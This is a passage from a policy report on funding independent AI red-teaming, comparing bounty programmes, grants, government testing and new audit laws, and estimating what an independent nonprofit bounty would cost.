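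A testing firm can depend on a developer financially even if its contract lets it publish whatever it likes. A firm that gets 60% of its income from one developer could lose most of its business by publishing a harsh report about that developer's models.

The table compares seven arrangements, three of which this report has not yet discussed. 0DIN is a bounty that Mozilla runs on other companies' models, the AI Safety Fund gives research grants, and a new Illinois law requires large developers to hire outside auditors.

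| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the targets | Who judges | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; testers need its permission |
| Gray Swan's shared contests | Mainly developers | Gray Swan and sponsors | Gray Swan, with government experts in 2025 | Mainly Gray Swan |
| AI Safety Fund | Developers and philanthropists | Applicants propose, the fund selects | Grantee | Grantee, within the grant's terms |
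| Government institute | Mainly taxpayers | Institute, though it needs developers' help with unreleased models | Institute | Institute, within any agreement with the developer |
| 0DIN | Mozilla | Testers, within 0DIN's scope | 0DIN | 0DIN |
| Illinois audit | Developer | State law | Auditor, whom the developer picks | Developer, with redactions |
| Rethink Priorities' proposed bounty | Philanthropist or government | Independent organiser | Independent organiser | Independent organiser |

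Only 0DIN and the proposed bounty give the developer none of the four powers. Even then, a developer may be able to close a tester's account, so an independent programme has reason to seek the developer's cooperation.

### The 2023 case for an independent bounty

Patrick Levermore wrote Rethink Priorities' report on AI safety bounties in the first half of 2023, after interviewing people at OpenAI, Anthropic, HackerOne and several safety organisations. He concluded that bounties were worth trying and compared three designs.

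In his preferred design, an independent organisation publishes a list of dangerous capabilities and pays anyone who gets a public model to demonstrate a listed capability that official testers had missed. Prizes would range from $1,000 to $1 million, though he expected nobody to win the largest. He estimated that a trial would take $500,000 in prizes and four months of staff time. Excluding staff time, a simpler contest run by a developer would cost about $50,000, and a week-long event for about 20 vetted testers to attack private systems would cost $260,000.

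Levermore argued for outside funding mainly because most of the benefit of safer AI goes to people other than whoever pays for the bounty. One of his contacts replied that companies already had enough reason to prevent misuse of their products. Levermore thought they would make some effort, but less than would be best for society. He also hoped that vivid examples of failure would persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously, and that bounties would reveal talented testers.

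Levermore's evidence that bounties would work was modest. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest had drawn 1,500 entries, but one researcher felt that none of them had told OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, and mainly blamed the contest's design. Levermore also calculated that software bounties attract about one participant for every $50 in prizes. He got that figure by dividing HackerOne's payouts by its registered users, fewer than 1% of whom had ever earned a cash prize, so it is a poor guide to how much prize money it takes to get people to work rather than just register.

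Levermore worried that bounties could leave the public less informed. People were already posting jailbreaks online for free, and a developer could pay them to keep quiet instead. He therefore wanted organisers to publish every submission that was safe to release. He also warned that testers might produce something dangerous, such as a working phishing campaign against real people, and recommended a yearly review of whether public testing was still safe.

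Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have set up bounties for selected testers, much like his third design, and kept all four powers. Their nondisclosure terms make his worry about secrecy look justified. No one seems to have tried his preferred design on the scale he proposed. The 2025 Misalignment Bounty covered a similar subject, but it rewarded only nine entries.

His cost estimates now look too low, because he allowed only two weeks of researchers' time to set the criteria for a developer's contest and judge the entries. OpenAI's staff had judged the 1,500 entries to their contest in a few days. If they worked five eight-hour days, they spent under two minutes on each entry. Judging 1,500 entries would take 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work, if each took the hour and a half that curl's team spent on a typical report.

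### Developers, governments and donors

Developers have the most money and the most obvious conflict of interest. A developer can easily afford a bounty for as long as its model sells, but can also end it after an embarrassing result. In a shared contest like Gray Swan's, sponsors can split the cost, but they may still all want to avoid tests that would embarrass every one of them.

The AI Safety Fund makes testers more independent of developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropists, and it has received more than $10 million in total. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund's latest round gave over $5 million to 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals, an average of at least $450,000 each. The projects include automated red-teaming for biological risks and tests of whether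 AI agents could help cause large-scale harm.

The fund became less independent after its outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced its own closure in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies founded, now manages the fund. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped research projects, so the fund is a poor fit for anyone who needs to maintain a test for five years.

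Governments can offer larger sums. The UK AI Security Institute awarded £27 million to 60 research projects in early 2026, in grants of up to £1 million (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). The money was not all public, since OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, equal to roughly a fifth of the awards, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. The grants pay for research on making AI systems safe, much of which will not involve testing anyone's product.

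Governments mostly hire organisations to do the testing. The UK, for example, has a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, and in 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does some of its model testing by arrangement with the developers. A government can fund tests without a developer's approval, but it may want its own country's AI industry to look good, and a new minister can cancel a programme.

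A government could also pay individual testers. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal that Congress create AI safety bounties through the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, on the grounds that companies do too little testing after release. The office ran a bias bounty in 2024. A follow-up to Levermore's report, hosted by AI Safety Fundamentals (2024), explores government bounties as an addition to formal audits.

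Philanthropists can pay for work that has no customer and let the testers control the findings. Their donations for such work have often been small, like the $50,000 that individual donors gave to maintain Inspect Evals. Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, who supports the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. An independent programme should publish its donors' investments in the companies it tests, though Tallinn's investment doesn't make his donations suspect.

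Insurers have a financial reason to learn which AI systems are likely to fail. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has combined insurance for AI agents with testing since 2025. But an insurer will pay mainly for tests of harms it covers, and it may prefer not to share the results with its competitors.

A compulsory levy would provide steadier funding than any of these. American public companies already pay a fee that funds the board overseeing their auditors. A similar levy of 0.1% of revenue on an AI developer with $500 million in revenue would raise $500,000 a year, and the developer could not withdraw the money after a bad result. But the levy would require a new law, and AI developers would probably lobby over how the money was spent.

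### Mozilla and other buyers of findings

0DIN pays between $500 and $15,000 for flaws in widely used models, whether or not their developers take part. Its October 2026 terms cover commercial and open-source models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Nobody may claim a reward for a flaw in the product of a company they work for or do business with.

Testers can send 0DIN a short summary before submitting a full report. Within three working days, 0DIN tells them whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much they might be paid. This makes them less likely to write a long report that earns nothing. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, had proposed a similar arrangement to Levermore. Testers would propose a problem and agree on a prize before investigating it.

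0DIN also pays some people who report a flaw that someone else has already reported. For a minor flaw, the first person to report it gets the full reward, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth. If the reward is $500, the three together receive $850. For more serious flaws, people who report the same flaw within a week split one reward.

The arrangement frees testers from the developer but makes them depend heavily on Mozilla. Rewards are at 0DIN's discretion. 0DIN also has sole discretion to decide when a flaw no longer seriously affects mainstream models, and it publishes the flaw once it has made that decision.

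Mozilla has a commercial interest in the findings. According to CyberSecTools, a directory of security products, the bounty has more than 2,300 participants, and their findings are used in a scanner, a threat intelligence service and defensive software. Selling these products could give 0DIN an income that doesn't come from the developers it investigates. It could also give 0DIN a reason to publish slowly, because customers will pay less for information that everyone can get for free. 0DIN could ease that concern by reporting how long it holds each finding. It does release some things for free, including a scanner with 179 tests.

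Software companies have bought findings about other companies' products for years. Trend Micro, for example, runs the Zero Day Initiative, whose Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin included AI targets in May 2026. These buyers are a good source of money for finding flaws that threaten their customers' security, but they have much less reason to pay someone who shows that a homework tutor gives worse help to pupils with foreign names.

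### When the developer will not or cannot pay

Some developers of open-weight models pay for outside tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* lists work by Gray Swan and the security company Irregular, and a public bounty contest. But the developer of a popular model may be a small university group, or may have moved on to other products while thousands of businesses still run the old model.

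The businesses that use such a model would benefit from testing, but each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Suppose 50 companies would each gain $10,000 from a round of testing that costs $100,000. Together they would gain $500,000, yet none would sensibly pay for it alone. The companies that rent out computing for such models could fund the testing by collecting a small contribution from every customer. Otherwise the money has to come from a government, a philanthropist or a buyer like 0DIN.

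An independent programme can easily test open-weight models, but repairs are harder to arrange. Even the Internet Bug Bounty, which shared its rewards with the projects that had to fix the flaws, paused when researchers found flaws faster than the projects could fix them. A funder for open-weight models should therefore set aside money for somebody to build a filter or warn the model's users. Otherwise, it would be paying for working attacks on models that nobody will repair.

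### Paid work from audits and pledges

New laws will create some demand for outside examination, though much of the work will be checking documents. Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2028 and covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations.

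The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. In principle, an auditor could do this without running the model. The law creates demand for testers indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, so a company that promises outside tests will have to show the auditor that it arranged them.

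Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The developer also publishes the report and may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation of the Illinois act and $3 million for later ones.

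This work will go mainly to firms, because an auditor needs experience employing or contracting technical experts. Individual testers could work for those firms. If ten developers each paid $500,000 for an annual audit and the auditors spent a tenth of that on freelance testing, testers would share $500,000 a year. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that the law alone won't support a large community of independent testers.

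California passed two related laws in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *AB 1405*) and creates a registry for people and organisations that audit AI. Registering does not bring auditors customers, and high fees could exclude individuals. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 200 auditors had to cover the lower figure, each would owe $25,000 a year.

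The other law, SB 813, requires a state agency to set standards by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". Individuals, nonprofits and universities can apply, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. Companies don't have to hire an approved organization, but they might choose to because a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone later sues over harm from their AI.

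The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more useful to people who test models. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release. This access could help small research teams, but it doesn't pay for their time.

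Companies have also made voluntary promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see far more than a bounty hunter, but they would depend on the host company for daily access. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor. Embedded evaluation could pay the salaries of individual experts, probably through evaluation organisations, while the auditing will mostly pay firms. Testers can't count on either source of funding, since the companies may drop a voluntary promise.

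### What an independent programme would cost

Suppose a nonprofit wants to pay for flaws in any widely used model and to rerun ten safety tests on 12 new model versions a year. It receives 1,000 reports, of which 15% are valid, the share that curl saw for most of its bounty's life. Published costs provide a basis for several parts of its budget:

- **Rewards:** The security company Sophos paid $59,400 for just over 52 reports in 2025, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, or about $1,140 each.
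- **Triage:** Reviewers spend an hour and a half on every report, as at curl, and an assumed six more hours on each valid one. An hour costs $100, close to what Arcadia Impact budgeted for its engineers.
- **Coordinator:** One person costs $87,000, the average that Apart Research planned to spend on each of its staff.
- **Routine reruns:** Maintaining each test costs £4,000 a year, by Arcadia's figures, and each of the 120 reruns costs $685, as for the homework tutor.

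The remaining figures are assumptions. The nonprofit reruns two reports for every valid one, with 100 trials each at 50 cents a trial. Legal advice and insurance cost $60,000, and the reserve is 15% of all other costs.

The last two columns show what happens if the number of reports doubles. In one, the new reports are as good as the old ones, and in the other, only 5% of the new reports are valid, as during curl's flood of AI-written reports in 2025.

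| Item | 1,000 reports | 2,000, same quality | 2,000, new ones mostly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | $171,000 | $342,000 | $228,000 |
| Triage | $240,000 | $480,000 | $420,000 |
| Coordinator | $87,000 | $87,000 | $87,000 |
| Computing | $15,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Legal cover | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Routine reruns | $136,000 | $136,000 | $136,000 |
| Reserve | $106,000 | $170,000 | $143,000 |
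| **Total** | **$815,000** | **$1,305,000** | **$1,094,000** |

Only about a fifth of the original budget goes to people who find flaws. Triage already costs more than rewards in that budget, and its cost rises by the most dollars in both cases. When most of the new reports are bad, it also rises by the largest percentage, 75% compared with 33% for rewards.

The nonprofit could reduce this cost by requiring testers to submit a script that reproduces each attack. If that cut the first check from 90 minutes to 30, the triage cost in the last column would fall from $420,000 to $220,000. The nonprofit should also announce in advance that it will stop accepting reports when its reviewers are fully booked, since testers would probably prefer a closed programme to one that keeps them waiting for months.

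The rewards in this budget suit ordinary flaws, since even Sophos, which offered up to $80,000, paid far less on average. A universal jailbreak of a biological safeguard would need a much larger reward than an ordinary flaw. The reserve could cover three at Anthropic's top rate of $35,000, but a fourth would have to wait for next year's money, so the nonprofit should limit how many large rewards it promises.

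An average grant from the AI Safety Fund's latest round would fund the original programme for less than seven months. If the nonprofit limited each funder to a quarter of its income, it would need at least four funders, each giving up to about $204,000 a year. If one left after an unwelcome finding, the reserve would cover roughly half of its annual contribution. If funders committed for three years, with no right to choose targets or delay publication, the nonprofit would have time to find a replacement.
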